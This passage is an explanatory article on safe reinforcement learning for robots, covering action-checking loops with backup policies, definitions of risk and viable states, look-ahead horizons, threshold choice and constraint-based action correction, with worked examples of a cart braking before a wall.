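# How reinforcement learning systems identify risky actions, and the risk of damage while they learn

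## Trial-and-error learning and the check on each action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The system acts, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earn higher scores. Engineers like the method for robots because they don't have to program the movements in advance or write equations for everything in the robot's surroundings. But the robot has to try actions to learn, and some of them can damage the robot or whatever is near it. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning look for ways to prevent this damage, both during training and afterwards. One method checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces dangerous actions with safer ones.

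### A robot arm as a decision process

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, for example, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) trained an industrial arm with seven joints in a physics simulator to reach randomly placed target points while other objects moved around it. At each time step, which lasts a tenth of a second, the computer reads the *state*: the position, speed and acceleration of every joint, and the locations of the obstacles and the target. The *policy*, a neural network, maps that state to an *action*, in this case a set of seven numbers between −1 and 1, one per joint. Each number sets a joint's acceleration within the range that the joint can manage at that moment. After the arm moves, the computer calculates a *reward*, which in this task is the distance by which the tip of the arm has come closer to the target during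 the step. The reward is negative if the tip has moved away. An *episode* is one run of this process from a starting state until time runs out or, in many set-ups, until something goes wrong.

The standard formal description of all this is the Markov decision process. It has five parts: the set of states S, the set of actions A, the probabilities P with which an action in one state leads to each possible next state, the reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the arm got there. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards:

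Gₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ) + γ·R(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ²·R(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …

With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward ten seconds (100 steps) away counts for about 37% of its full value. In *model-free* reinforcement learning, the kind discussed here, the algorithm works without P and learns what an action leads to by having the robot perform it.

The network in such a system usually outputs a bell curve for each joint, and the computer draws the action from that curve. The width of the curve makes the arm try different actions, which is known as exploration, and the curve usually narrows as training goes on. Engineers typically start with random weights in the network, so the centres of the first curves have nothing to do with the task or the table in front of the arm. Kiemel (2024) points out in the doctoral thesis *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning* that the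 first actions are therefore in effect random.

Random actions can quickly damage a robot arm. In simulations by Kiemel and colleagues, an arm moving at random with no check on its actions collided after 2.6 to 3.4 seconds on average, depending on the surroundings, which is about thirty decisions. In 60 to 83% of cases, it hit the table or itself rather than a moving obstacle. An hour of such movement would include more than a thousand collisions, and real training runs can last far longer. Kiemel and colleagues mention a grasping task for which real robots needed four months to gather about 800 hours of data.

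### Why a penalty comes too late

A failure is any event that the designers want never to happen, such as a collision or a fall. To discourage collisions, they can assign a low reward to an action that ends in one, or end the episode there so that the arm receives no further reward. Both measures make failures rarer in the course of training, but Kiemel notes that neither has any effect at the beginning.

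When the arm draws an action that swings it into the table, the reward for that step is low. The algorithm stores the state, the action and the reward with the rest of a batch of experience. Only when the batch is complete does it adjust the network's weights, so that this action becomes less probable in this state and similar ones. A penalty for colliding therefore has no effect until the first collision, because until then it has not changed any reward. One collision also changes little, because the algorithm that Kiemel uses, proximal policy optimisation, discourages large changes to the policy in any single update, since these make learning unstable. The arm therefore has to collide many times, in many different postures, before it learns to avoid collisions wherever they can happen. A graded penalty, which sets in at some distance from the obstacle, lets the algorithm start learning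 before contact, but the first batch of actions is still just as random.

Systems trained with penalties can also keep breaking limits after training ends. Kiemel trained a simulated seven-joint arm to move its joints as fast as possible without exceeding their position and speed limits. One version of the reward dropped to zero whenever a joint broke a limit; another began to shrink once a joint passed half of its permitted range or speed. Kiemel then recorded 1,000 five-second movements from each trained network. At 240 decisions per second, 52.7% of the movements broke a limit under the first scheme and 8.0% under the second. But the second scheme also made the arm slower. Its joints averaged 51% of their top speed, compared with 91% for an arm whose action space made violations impossible. This is a hard test for penalties, because the task itself pushes the arm against its limits and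 losing one step's reward is a mild punishment. A heavier penalty might have reduced the violations further, but it would still have applied only after a violation had happened.

Many engineers train a policy in simulation first, where collisions do no damage. But a simulator is never an exact copy of the world, and moving from simulation to a real robot can itself raise the probability of a failure. In another of Kiemel's tasks, an arm had to keep a ball on a moving plate. The trained network succeeded in 98.6% of simulated runs and in 82% of 50 runs on a real arm. A dropped ball is harmless, but where the equivalent mistake is a collision with a person, training in simulation still leaves much of the risk. Gathering real-world experience efficiently is also an unsolved problem for some jobs, such as welding and grinding, because the robot permanently alters the objects it works on.

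### Changing the objective or changing the action

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) divides the field's methods into two families. One changes what the algorithm maximises, while the other keeps the objective but changes how the robot explores. Later authors, including Kiemel, have kept this broad division.

There are several ways to change the objective. A worst-case criterion ranks policies by their worst outcome instead of their average. Kiemel gives the example of a robot that can take a fast route, where it occasionally collides, or a slow route, where it never does. If the fast route has a higher average return, an ordinary algorithm will settle on it, and a worst-case algorithm may not. However, a worst-case criterion can also ruin performance on the task. A risk-sensitive criterion subtracts a weighted measure of risk from the return.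 Geibel and Wysotzki's 2005 method uses the probability of ending in an error state as that measure. García and Fernández observe that the algorithm has to visit error states repeatedly before it can estimate this probability, which is the same problem that penalties have.

A third way is to add constraints, which turns the problem into a *constrained* Markov decision process. Each transition now carries a cost as well as a reward, and the designer sets a limit c. The limit can apply in two quite different ways. A cumulative limit applies to the expected total over time:

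E[C₀ + γ·C₁ + γ²·C₂ + …] ≤ c

where Cₖ is the cost of the k-th transition. The energy use of a mobile robot is a natural case, because the robot can spend freely at one moment and save at another, provided that the total stays within the capacity of the battery. An instantaneous limit, also called a state-wise limit, applies to every transition separately:

Cₖ ≤ c for every k

Collisions call for a limit that applies at every step. Suppose that a collision has a cost of 1 and that the limit on the expected undiscounted total per episode is 0.01. A policy that causes one collision in a hundred episodes then satisfies the cumulative limit. If c is zero and no costs are negative, the two kinds of limit are equivalent in theory, but an algorithm that learns the costs from experience still starts without knowing them. Kiemel adds that a limit on collisions must also hold between decision steps,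 since the arm keeps moving during the tenth of a second between them. It is also unclear what cost to assign to a single transition, because a movement that looks harmless now may make a collision unavoidable later.

Constraints also differ in strength. A hard constraint guarantees that the limit holds, a probabilistic one guarantees it with a stated probability, and a soft one only encourages it. Hard constraints are preferable for the safety of moving machines, but they require assumptions about how the surroundings will behave, and these cannot always be made.

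The second family in the 2015 survey includes methods that start the robot off with a teacher's demonstrations, methods in which a teacher steps in with advice, and methods that use a measure of risk to guide exploration. Kiemel narrows the family to methods that adjust the selected action. This makes sense because, as García and Fernández concede, a good start does not protect the robot during the exploration that follows. They also concede that the families overlap, since a new objective changes exploration too.

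The more useful test of any method is whether it has any effect in the first minutes. García and Fernández list a failure to detect risky situations from the early steps as a drawback of worst-case and risk-sensitive objectives, and also of risk-directed exploration, which belongs to their second family. They share this drawback because, under random exploration, the robot must enter a bad state before anything can mark that state as bad. In a dangerous environment, it therefore cannot avoid bad states entirely without knowledge from some other source. Intervening in actions protects an untrained robot only if that knowledge is in place before the robot moves.

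### The checking loop

The methods that adjust actions share a simple loop. It involves two policies. The *task policy* is the one in training, the one that should end up doing the job. The *backup policy* is a separate policy or controller whose only aim is to avoid failure. In the arm's case, each tenth of a second goes as follows:

1. The task policy receives the state and proposes an action. Nothing moves yet.
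2. The check takes the state and the proposed action and estimates the *risk*, roughly the probability that a failure will follow.
3. The computer compares the estimate with a *risk threshold* that the designers have chosen.
4. If the estimate is at or below the threshold, the arm executes the proposed action. If it is above, the arm executes an action from the backup policy instead.
5. The arm reaches a new state, and the loop starts again.

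On a real robot arm, all the computing has to fit into the time between decisions, which rules out some otherwise attractive checks. Unlike penalties, the loop that checks each action works from the first action, because the check does not depend on how good the task policy is, and the same loop can stay in place after training.

The share of the task policy's actions that the check replaces is the *adjustment rate*, and it can be low. In one simulated environment, Kiemel and colleagues had two objects circle the arm on predictable paths while the arm received random actions. They used a check that covered the next two seconds and started only from states in which the backup policy could avoid a collision. With the check, the average time to a collision rose from under three seconds to more than 2,000 seconds, and only 7.5% of the actions were replaced. So with a competent backup policy available,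 more than nine in ten random actions were harmless, and the collisions came from the small remainder.

Safety reduces task performance more when the future is harder to predict. In another environment, where balls flew at the arm from random directions, the researchers trained the arm on the reaching task with two thresholds, set so that the check initially replaced 15% or 30% of actions. The stricter threshold lengthened the average time between collisions from 69 seconds to between 83 and 89, depending on the type of check, but it reduced the number of targets the trained arm reached from about 0.7 per second to 0.5. Each replacement prevents the arm from carrying out an action chosen by the task policy, and if the check replaced every action, only the backup policy would control the arm.

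In this loop, the system must recognise a risky action and find a better one. Engineers handle the second task by computing the nearest action that satisfies the constraints, using a controller from classical control theory, or training a backup policy beforehand. The tasks are related, because whether an action is risky depends partly on how well the backup policy can return the arm to safety afterwards. The following sections deal with recognition, because even a perfect backup policy is useless if nothing triggers it in time.

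To recognise a risky action, the check needs some knowledge of what the action would lead to, and Kiemel names four sources of that knowledge. A designer can write a safety heuristic, a rule made for the particular task, such as keeping the tip of the arm inside an imaginary sphere. A designer can also supply a dynamics model, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The computer can run a background simulation, which simulates the physics of the action and its aftermath before the robot carries it out. Finally, engineers can train a detector on data collected in the robot's environment. Kiemel warns that whoever collects this data must take special care not to damage the robot, since such a detector learns partly from examples of failure.

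## What it means for an action to be risky

The checking loop compares one number, the risk of the proposed action, with a threshold. Calculating this number for a seven-joint arm requires a computer, but for a cart on a straight track it is simple enough to do by hand.

### A cart in front of a wall

The cart is 1.25 m from a wall and moves towards it at 2 m/s. Every 0.1 s it chooses one of three actions: accelerate at 2 m/s², brake at 2 m/s², or coast at constant speed. The only failure is hitting the wall. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, gives the distance that such a vehicle needs to stop from speed v if it can brake at a:

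d(v) = v²/2a

At 2 m/s the cart needs 1.00 m, so it has 25 cm to spare. After one more step, its situation depends on the action it took:

| Action | Distance left | Speed | Distance needed to stop | To spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 1.04 m | 2.2 m/s | 1.21 m | −0.17 m |
| Coast | 1.05 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.00 m | 0.05 m |
| Brake | 1.06 m | 1.8 m/s | 0.81 m | 0.25 m |

None of these actions makes the cart hit the wall within the step. But if the cart accelerates, a crash is certain. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it reaches the wall about 0.7 s later, still moving at 0.8 m/s.

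Some actions cause a failure immediately. If the cart were 0.15 m from the wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s, it would hit the wall whatever action it took, because even when braking it travels 0.19 m in one step. A check that looked only for immediate collisions would be easy to build but almost useless, because by the time it rejected an action, no other action could prevent the collision.

Accelerating at 1.25 m takes the cart into an *unviable state*, in which no failure has happened yet but none of the available actions can prevent one. Roboticists who work on collision avoidance call this an "inevitable collision state". The check has to reject the action that leads into such a state, because no later action can prevent the failure.

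Often nobody can know whether an action will lead to a failure, only how probable a failure is. Suppose the track is wet in one run out of fifty, which makes the cart's brakes slightly weaker, and the cart cannot detect this. If it coasts and then brakes, it stops 5 cm from the wall when the track is dry but hits the wall when the track is wet, so the risk of coasting is 2%.

### Viable states

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, define viability in a way that allows for such randomness. Let S_safe be the set of all states that are not failures themselves. The set of viable states is then

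S_V = { s : there is a policy π with Pr(sₜ ∈ S_safe for every t ≤ T | s₀ = s, π) ≥ 1 − δ }

A state is viable if at least one policy, starting from it, avoids failure for the next T steps with a probability of at least 1 − δ. T is the horizon, and δ is the probability of failure that the designers tolerate. All other states are unviable. A viable action leads from a viable state to another viable state. The name S_safe can be misleading, because the set includes the state in which the cart has just accelerated but nothing has gone wrong yet.

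On a dry track, the cart's motion involves no chance, so every probability is 0 or 1 and δ makes no difference, but T still matters. With T = 6, the state after accelerating counts as viable, because a braking cart has still not reached the wall after 0.6 s. With T = 7, the same state is unviable. The shorter horizon delays the warning and, worse, lets a state count as viable when it has no viable action, because one step later the cart is within six steps of a certain crash whatever it did in between.

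When chance plays a part, the formula can classify a state as unviable even if failure is unlikely. With δ = 0.01, for example, a state from which even the best policy fails 2% of the time is unviable. Eisele and colleagues describe unviable states as those in which failure is unavoidable with high probability, which is a stronger condition than their formula requires.

In *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues wrote about industrial plants and used a finer grading. They call a transition *fatal* if its reward falls below a limit that the designers set. A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from then on. A state is *critical* if some policy can guarantee this, but at least one available action would be fatal or lead to a supercritical state. All other states are *safe*. An action takes the grade of its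 worst possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is.

By this grading, the cart at 1.25 m is in a critical state, because accelerating is a supercritical action. Coasting and braking are critical actions, because accelerating next would still make a crash certain. The cart would have to brake for half a second, down to 1 m/s, before it could take any of the three actions without making a crash certain. A poor choice in a safe state can therefore still be corrected, but in a critical state the backup policy may have to act immediately.

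Hans and colleagues tested their method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine, in which a high reward doesn't mean that a state is safe. More fuel produces more power, but it also makes the combustion chamber hum, and heavy humming damages the turbine. At each step the controller can change the fuel level, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.05. The new humming is twice the new fuel level times the old humming, so it grows when the fuel level is above 0.5. In the simulation's equations, reaching a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 4 gives a reward of about 2.7, more than twice the optimal policy's average. But even if the controller then cuts the fuel as fast as it can, the humming rises to 6.8 and then to 10.9, and the second transition has a reward of about −2, well below the fatal limit of −1. No other pair of actions gives a better result. A check based only on the current reward would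 therefore have allowed the action that led to this state.

### Risk as a probability

An action that leads to a supercritical state once in a million attempts gets the same grade from Hans and colleagues as one that leads there every second time. This is reasonable for a turbine with predictable dynamics, but among moving people it would make nearly every movement supercritical. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, use a graded measure instead. They mark a set Φ of error states, which end the episode, and define the risk of a state s under a policy π as the probability of ever entering one:

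ρ^π(s) = Pr(sᵢ ∈ Φ for some i | s₀ = s, π)

The risk of an action is the average risk of the states it can lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

ρ^π(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ρ^π(s′)

The risk of an action a is the probability that the robot enters an error state if it takes a once and then follows policy π. If an episode's total penalty is 1 when it enters an error state and 0 otherwise, the expected penalty equals this probability, so algorithms that learn expected rewards can also learn risk.

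This risk differs from the variability of the return, which is what investors usually mean by risk. Geibel and Wysotzki found that a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible can have a return no more variable than that of a policy that heads for the goal. An algorithm that reduces variance could therefore select a policy that reliably reaches an error state.

The definition also assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the danger. Geibel and Wysotzki discuss a tank with random inflows and a controlled outlet. A controller that receives only the time as input cannot tell when the tank is about to overflow, but one with a record of having kept the outlet shut can. A cart that measured its distance from the wall but not its speed could not distinguish a harmless approach from a fatal one.

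They also propose a *discounted* risk, which gives less weight to errors further in the future and makes the learning algorithm more stable. But the result is no longer the probability of failure. For example, once the cart accelerates, it is certain to hit the wall. If it then brakes fully, it hits the wall in the eighth step, counting from the decision to accelerate. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted risk of accelerating is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. A designer who took this for a probability and set the threshold at 0.5 would let the cart accelerate, even though it is certain to crash. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with the discounted risk but comparing the undiscounted risk with the threshold.

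### The policy that takes over next

The π in these formulas is easy to overlook, but the risk of an action can range from 0 to 100% depending on it. Coasting leaves the cart 5 cm to spare. If a backup policy then brakes fully, the cart stops in time. If the task policy accelerates instead, the cart has 0.84 m left and needs 1.21 m. The table gives the risk of each first action under different policies for what follows, on a dry track:

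| Policy after the first action | Accelerate | Coast | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy that always accelerates | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Current policy that brakes in 90% of steps and otherwise coasts | 100% | 58% | 11% |
| Backup policy that brakes at only 1.8 m/s² | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Backup policy that brakes at 2 m/s² | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Best possible policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The figure is as high as 58%, even though the policy usually brakes, because after coasting once the cart must brake in each of the next eight steps. Coasting again at any speed above 0.5 m/s uses up more than the spare 5 cm. The cart brakes eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and some of those runs still fail at lower speeds.

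The *current policy* is whatever controls the robot at this stage of training, including any actions the check substitutes. Risk under this policy predicts what will actually happen, so it is the natural quantity for an algorithm that learns from the robot's own experience. However, as Kiemel notes, this risk changes whenever the task policy changes, so the estimate needs updating throughout training. It can also be uninformative at the beginning, when the robot most needs protection. For example, under a policy that always accelerates, all three actions have the same risk, so comparing them does not favor braking.

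Defining risk in terms of a *fixed backup policy* avoids both problems. The risk of an action is then the probability that the backup policy will fail if it takes over in the next state. Engineers can estimate this once and reuse it for several tasks. The definition also suits the checking loop, because if the estimate is correct and close to zero for an approved action, the backup policy can still save the robot after the next step, whatever the task policy proposes there.

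A weak backup policy makes the check reject actions that a better one would make safe. With gentle brakes of 1.8 m/s², the cart needs 1.11 m to stop from 2 m/s, so the check must reject coasting, although full braking would have made it harmless. Hans and colleagues saw this effect in their turbine simulation. They estimated the lowest reward that would occur if the controller took an action and then followed the backup policy. One backup policy was a simple controller that they specified in advance, and the other was learned from a teacher's short demonstration of 324 transitions. Exploration stayed safe with both, but with the learned policy the check classed actions as unsafe earlier than necessary, and the controller explored a smaller area. The two runs also differed in how they planned routes to unexplored states, so the backup policy may not account for the whole difference. The smaller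 area mattered little, since one of the two learning algorithms that the researchers applied to the collected data found an optimal policy from either run.

The definition of viability refers to the *best possible policy*. No other policy has a lower risk, so a check based on it rejects the fewest actions. But finding out whether any policy could save the robot requires either a search through all policies or a mathematical argument that covers them all. Eisele and colleagues consider it infeasible to evaluate the whole state space for the more complex systems they study, such as a simulated walking robot.

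This standard is also dangerous if the robot does not have the best policy. Suppose a check approves coasting because full braking could still stop the cart, but the installed backup policy brakes at only 1.8 m/s². When the task policy then proposes to accelerate, the check rejects this and hands control to the backup policy, which brakes too weakly to stop the cart in time, and the cart hits the wall at about 0.5 m/s. For a working check, the fixed backup policy is therefore usually the better reference.

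### How far ahead to look

A cart that looks only half a second ahead would treat accelerating as safe, because it could then brake fully and not reach the wall within that time. Fraichard argues from examples like this that any finite horizon can be too short, since a collision may come just after it ends. A robot should therefore reason over an infinite time, or at least until it reaches a goal state that is itself safe.

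This does not always require an infinite calculation. If only the robot moves, Fraichard accepts a horizon equal to the time it needs to stop. After one step of acceleration, the cart needs 1.1 s to stop, so a check covering 1.2 s is enough, because the cart can then stay in front of the fixed wall forever.

If the wall moves towards the cart at 0.2 m/s, and the cart can reverse, stopping is no longer enough. Fraichard's formula for the necessary distance becomes (v + v_wall)²/2a, because the cart must brake and then reverse until it moves as fast as the wall. Coasting leaves the cart 1.03 m from the wall, but it now needs 1.21 m, so coasting, which was harmless in front of a fixed wall, is now fatal. Even if the cart brakes in time, it must keep reversing for as long as the wall keeps coming, which it can do only if there is room behind it.

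Fraichard applied his argument to robots that had worked among crowds, including the museum guides Rhino and Minerva and an automated wheelchair. The guides' collision avoidance treated moving people as stationary objects. The wheelchair took people's speed into account but ignored collisions more than a certain time ahead. Yet none of these robots had noticeable problems with collisions. Fraichard conjectures that people avoided the robots. He did not test this, but a record without collisions cannot show that a robot's collision avoidance works if everyone nearby is also trying to avoid collisions.

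The argument is hard to apply where no state is permanently safe. In *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments*, Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2012) consider a robot that sees only part of its surroundings and knows nothing about how other objects will move except their maximum speed. To be certain of avoiding an object, the robot must assume that the object could be anywhere within a disc whose radius grows at this speed. The discs eventually cover the whole area, so every state leads to a possible collision, and a check with an infinite horizon would reject braking as well as accelerating.

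Bouraine and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker guarantee, *passive motion safety*, which means that if a collision happens, the robot will be at rest. The robot needs to check only as far ahead as the end of the longest braking manoeuvre it considers. It carries out an action only if it can still brake to a standstill from the next state without a collision. At the following step, it looks for another such action, and if it finds none, it starts the braking manoeuvre it has already verified. A robot that starts at rest therefore always has a permissible action.

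Under this guarantee, a stationary robot counts as safe even if a truck is about to hit it. No collisions would happen if every moving object followed the same rule, but people and falling boxes don't. The guarantee also assumes that stopping is possible, and an aircraft would need a different manoeuvre, such as circling. According to *Motion Safety with People*, a presentation on robots that share their workspace with people, designers must either minimise risk without a guarantee or guarantee something weaker than the absence of collisions.

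Randomness causes the same difficulty even without moving objects. Eisele and colleagues allow for disturbances of any size, which makes guarantees for all time impossible, so they use a finite horizon. Suppose even the best policy has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of failure at every step. At ten steps per second, the probability of failure within an hour is 97%, and over an infinite time it is 100% for every action. Over two seconds it is only 0.2%, which is low enough for differences between actions to be visible again.

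Fraichard's argument is therefore sound where the robot can reach a state that stays safe. Where it can't, all actions look equally bad over an infinite horizon, so the designers have to decide which period to consider. That period should cover at least the whole backup manoeuvre, since checking only the first half of a cart's braking doesn't show whether the cart will stop.

### Two kinds of error and the choice of threshold

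A check can make a mistake by approving a risky action (a *missed hazard*) or rejecting a safe one (a *false alarm*). Approving acceleration at 1.25 m is a missed hazard. Rejecting coasting is a false alarm if a backup policy with full brakes is ready to take over. Either mistake can come from a wrong risk estimate or from a reference policy that differs from the one that actually takes over. A horizon that is too short leads to missed hazards.

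On a real robot, missed hazards are easier to notice than false alarms. A missed hazard may end in a crash, but after a false alarm the robot carries out a different action, so nobody sees what the rejected one would have led to. Engineers who adjust a safety check only in response to accidents will therefore tend to make it stricter than necessary.

Raising the risk threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed hazards. A better estimate of the risk can reduce both kinds of error, but it cannot determine where the threshold should be. If a crash costs €2,000, an unnecessary intervention costs €1 in lost production, and the backup policy carries no risk, then replacing an action is worthwhile when its chance of causing a crash exceeds 1 in 2,000. Few people would accept the same threshold if a person were standing in front of the wall, even though the cart's stopping distance would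 be the same. Geibel and Wysotzki similarly consider it inappropriate to subtract the cost of an explosion from a chemical plant's yield when lives are at stake. They describe their threshold as the risk "we are willing to accept".

Their own example shows how this choice can lower the return. The algorithm steered towards two goals in a grid of 36 cells. Eleven cells along two edges were error states, and each move had a 21% chance of going in a wrong direction. The policy with the highest return scored 0.46 on average, but its risk exceeded the chosen threshold of 13% in two cells. The policy with the lowest risk stayed below the threshold in every cell outside the error states and scored 0.442, which is 4% lower. Whether that reduction is acceptable depends on what an error would lead to in practice, which the example doesn't specify.

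Designers can also choose a threshold by how many interventions they will tolerate, as Kiemel and colleagues did for their arm. In either case, the threshold applies to one action at a time and does not limit the risk of a whole run. An arm that decides ten times per second takes a hundred actions in ten seconds. If each approved action adds an independent 1% chance of a collision, the probability of at least one collision in that time is 63%.

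## Task-specific safety heuristics

Engineers often know what is dangerous in a task before the robot moves, and they can turn this knowledge into a rule. Such a safety heuristic needs no data, so it protects the robot from the first step. How well it works depends on which quantities the rule includes.

Suppose an engineer programs the cart in front of the wall to brake whenever it is within 1 m of the wall. At 3 m/s the cart needs 2.25 m to stop, so it brakes too late and hits the wall at 2.2 m/s. At 0.5 m/s it needs only about 0.06 m. It could accelerate for one more step from 19 cm away and still stop in time, so any braking between 1 m and 19 cm from the wall is a false alarm. At 2 m/s the cart needs exactly 1 m, but it decides only every tenth of a second. It can therefore be 1.1 m away at one decision and 0.9 m away at the next, in which case it brakes too late and hits the wall at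 0.6 m/s.

No fixed distance works for both speeds. Extending the limit to 3 m would stop the fast cart in time, but the slow cart would stop almost 3 m from the wall and stay there, because the rule allows only braking in that zone.

### Limits on position and movement

Simple rules like these can still work if the robot moves slowly and has plenty of room. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016), Gu, Holly and colleagues trained real seven-joint arms to open a door without demonstrations. They limited the speed and position of every joint and confined each arm's hand to an imaginary sphere. Before each movement, the computer used the joint angles to calculate where the commanded speeds would take the hand. If the hand would leave the sphere, the computer redirected its movement along the surface and added a small push towards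 the centre.

These limits were sufficient in experiments in which the arm touched nothing, but the researchers had to add heuristics for tasks with contact. A sphere that limits the hand's position allows both a gentle pull on a door handle and a blow to the door, because the hand is in the same place in both cases. It also doesn't restrict the elbow.

A heuristic can also prescribe the replacement action. *The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher et al., 2019) describes a robot that drives around on a table. When it gets too close to the edge, a hand-written backup policy makes it turn until it no longer faces the edge. The training algorithm does not update the task policy where the backup policy chooses the action, so the backup policy does not disturb what the robot learns elsewhere on the table. But the task policy also learns nothing from visits to the edge, so the robot may drive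 off the table if somebody later removes the backup policy.

Engineers can build some limits into the action space, so that actions don't have to be checked against them. For each joint of an arm, Kiemel calculates an upper and a lower trajectory that respect the limits on position, speed, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Every action the network can output corresponds to a movement between these two. If the cart could choose any acceleration between −2 and 2 m/s² and was moving toward the wall at 2 m/s from 1.25 m away, the highest acceleration after which it could still stop would be about 0.47 m/s². The action 1 would then mean 0.47 m/s² instead of 2, and the action −1 would still mean full braking, so even a network with random weights would not drive the cart into the wall.

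This works well for joint limits, because each joint has its own limits, which don't depend on the surroundings. Whether an arm hits a table depends on all its joints together, so narrowing each joint's range separately to prevent the collision would also rule out many harmless movements.

### Distance from known states

An engineer who can't specify what is dangerous may still be able to show the robot what is safe. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a controller that does the job safely but not very well. The computer stores states from its runs, and the robot then explores by adding small random changes to the controller's actions. The risk of a state s depends only on its distance from the nearest stored state sⱼ:

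risk(s) = 0 if minⱼ ‖s − sⱼ‖ < θ, and 1 otherwise

When the robot enters an unknown state, the original controller takes over and steers it back. García and Fernández applied the method to simulated car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and company management.

This rule measures unfamiliarity, which is not always the same as danger. Suppose the only demonstration for the cart starts 1.25 m from the wall at 2 m/s and brakes throughout, and θ is 0.3, with distance in metres and speed in metres per second. If the cart accelerates from the starting state, it enters the unviable state at 1.04 m and 2.2 m/s. That is 0.29 from the starting state, so the rule treats it as known. A cart 1.40 m from the wall at 1.7 m/s is 0.34 from the nearest demonstrated state, so the rule treats its state as unknown, although the cart is slower and further from the wall. With a smaller θ, the rule would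 treat the unviable state as unknown but leave less room for exploration.

The method also assumes that no stored state is close to a failure, and that the original controller can still save the robot after it enters an unfamiliar state. The method checks states rather than proposed actions, so it triggers one step later than the loop described earlier.

### A speed limit that falls with distance

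The cart's fixed rule failed because it ignored speed. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, use a rule that limits how fast a part of the robot may approach an obstacle, depending on how close it already is. They took the rule from a 2008 paper by Kanehiro and colleagues:

ḋ ≥ −ξ · (d − d_s) / (d_i − d_s)

Here d is the distance between the two objects and ḋ is its rate of change, which is negative while they approach. The rule applies only within the influence distance d_i. The security distance d_s is the smallest distance the designers want to allow, and ξ is the permitted approach speed at the influence distance.

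With d_i = 25 cm, d_s = 5 cm and ξ = 0.4 m/s, for example, the arm may approach an obstacle at up to 0.4 m/s from 25 cm away and up to 0.2 m/s from 15 cm away, but it may not move any closer once it is 5 cm away. If the gap shrinks to 3 cm, the arm must retreat at 0.04 m/s or faster.

The computer also has to find an action that obeys the rule. In Pham's system, an action is a list of small changes in the joint angles. Over one short step, each constraint is a linear inequality in these changes, so the computer can solve a quadratic program:

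minimise ½‖x − ã‖² subject to Gx ≤ h

The vector ã is the action the task policy proposed, x is the action the robot will carry out, and G and h contain the constraints. The solution is the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Suppose the proposed action turns two joints by 3° and 2°, but the constraints limit the total to 3°. The nearest permitted action turns them by 2° and 1°. An action that already satisfies all the constraints is left unchanged, and the arm can still make movements that don't bring it closer to an obstacle. This interferes less with the task than stopping the arm would.

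Pham and colleagues tested the method on an industrial arm with six joints, using 36 constraints on joint position, speed and torque, and 20 on collisions. In simulation, the arm trained for 7,000 episodes without a collision, while an arm trained with penalties alone did not learn to avoid the obstacle effectively. The corrections added about 4 milliseconds to each 60-millisecond step.

The results also depended on which actions the algorithm learned from. When it learned only from the corrected actions, the arm never learned to reach the target, probably because these actions were too different from those the network proposed. The best variant learned from both the proposed and the corrected actions, and subtracted the size of the constraint violation from the reward for the proposed action. It reached a given reward after 3,250 episodes, compared with 5,350 without constraints.

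The researchers then trained a real robot arm to reach a target without touching an obstacle, in this case a cake. This was an easy test of the rule because neither the target nor the cake moved, but the arm started with an untrained network and didn't hit the cake in six hours. Kiemel and colleagues later compared the method with a learned risk estimator among moving obstacles.

### When no action is permitted

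A quadratic program has a solution only if at least one action satisfies all its constraints. The distance rule does not guarantee this.

A safety rule can conflict with the limits on how fast the robot can brake. If the rule permits the cart to approach at 1 m/s at most from a distance of 1 m and the cart arrives there at 2 m/s, it would have to halve its speed at once. It can slow only to 1.8 m/s in one step, so no action the motor can carry out satisfies the rule. On an arm, collision constraints can conflict with torque limits in the same way.

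The constraints for two obstacles can also conflict. Suppose an arm with the settings above has a wall 7 cm to its right and an object 10 cm to its left, approaching at 0.3 m/s. At 10 cm, the rule allows the left gap to close at no more than 0.1 m/s, so the arm has to move right at 0.2 m/s or faster. At 7 cm from the wall, it may move right at no more than 0.04 m/s. No speed satisfies both constraints, although the arm has not touched anything and could perhaps escape upwards if the engineer had given it time. Pham's solver runs for ten iterations and outputs its last result, which must violate at least one constraint here.

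Zhao, He and Liu addressed this problem in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by combining distance and approach speed into a single safety index. They choose its parameters to suit the robot's acceleration limits, so that some permitted action always exists. For the cart, a rule that compares the distance from the wall with the stopping distance has this property, because a cart that has obeyed the rule so far can keep obeying it by braking fully.

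But their proof assumes that at most one obstacle is critical at any time. This assumption resolves the conflict with the brakes and excludes the case of the arm between the wall and the approaching object. The method also needs a simulator or another function that predicts the next state. Control engineers derive related rules, called barrier functions, from a model of the robot's dynamics.

### Requirements written in logic

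Some requirements concern a sequence of events rather than a single distance. For example, a 20-litre water tank with an inlet valve must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three steps to protect the valve. At each step, an open valve lets in 1 or 2 litres, and consumers draw 0 or 1 litre.

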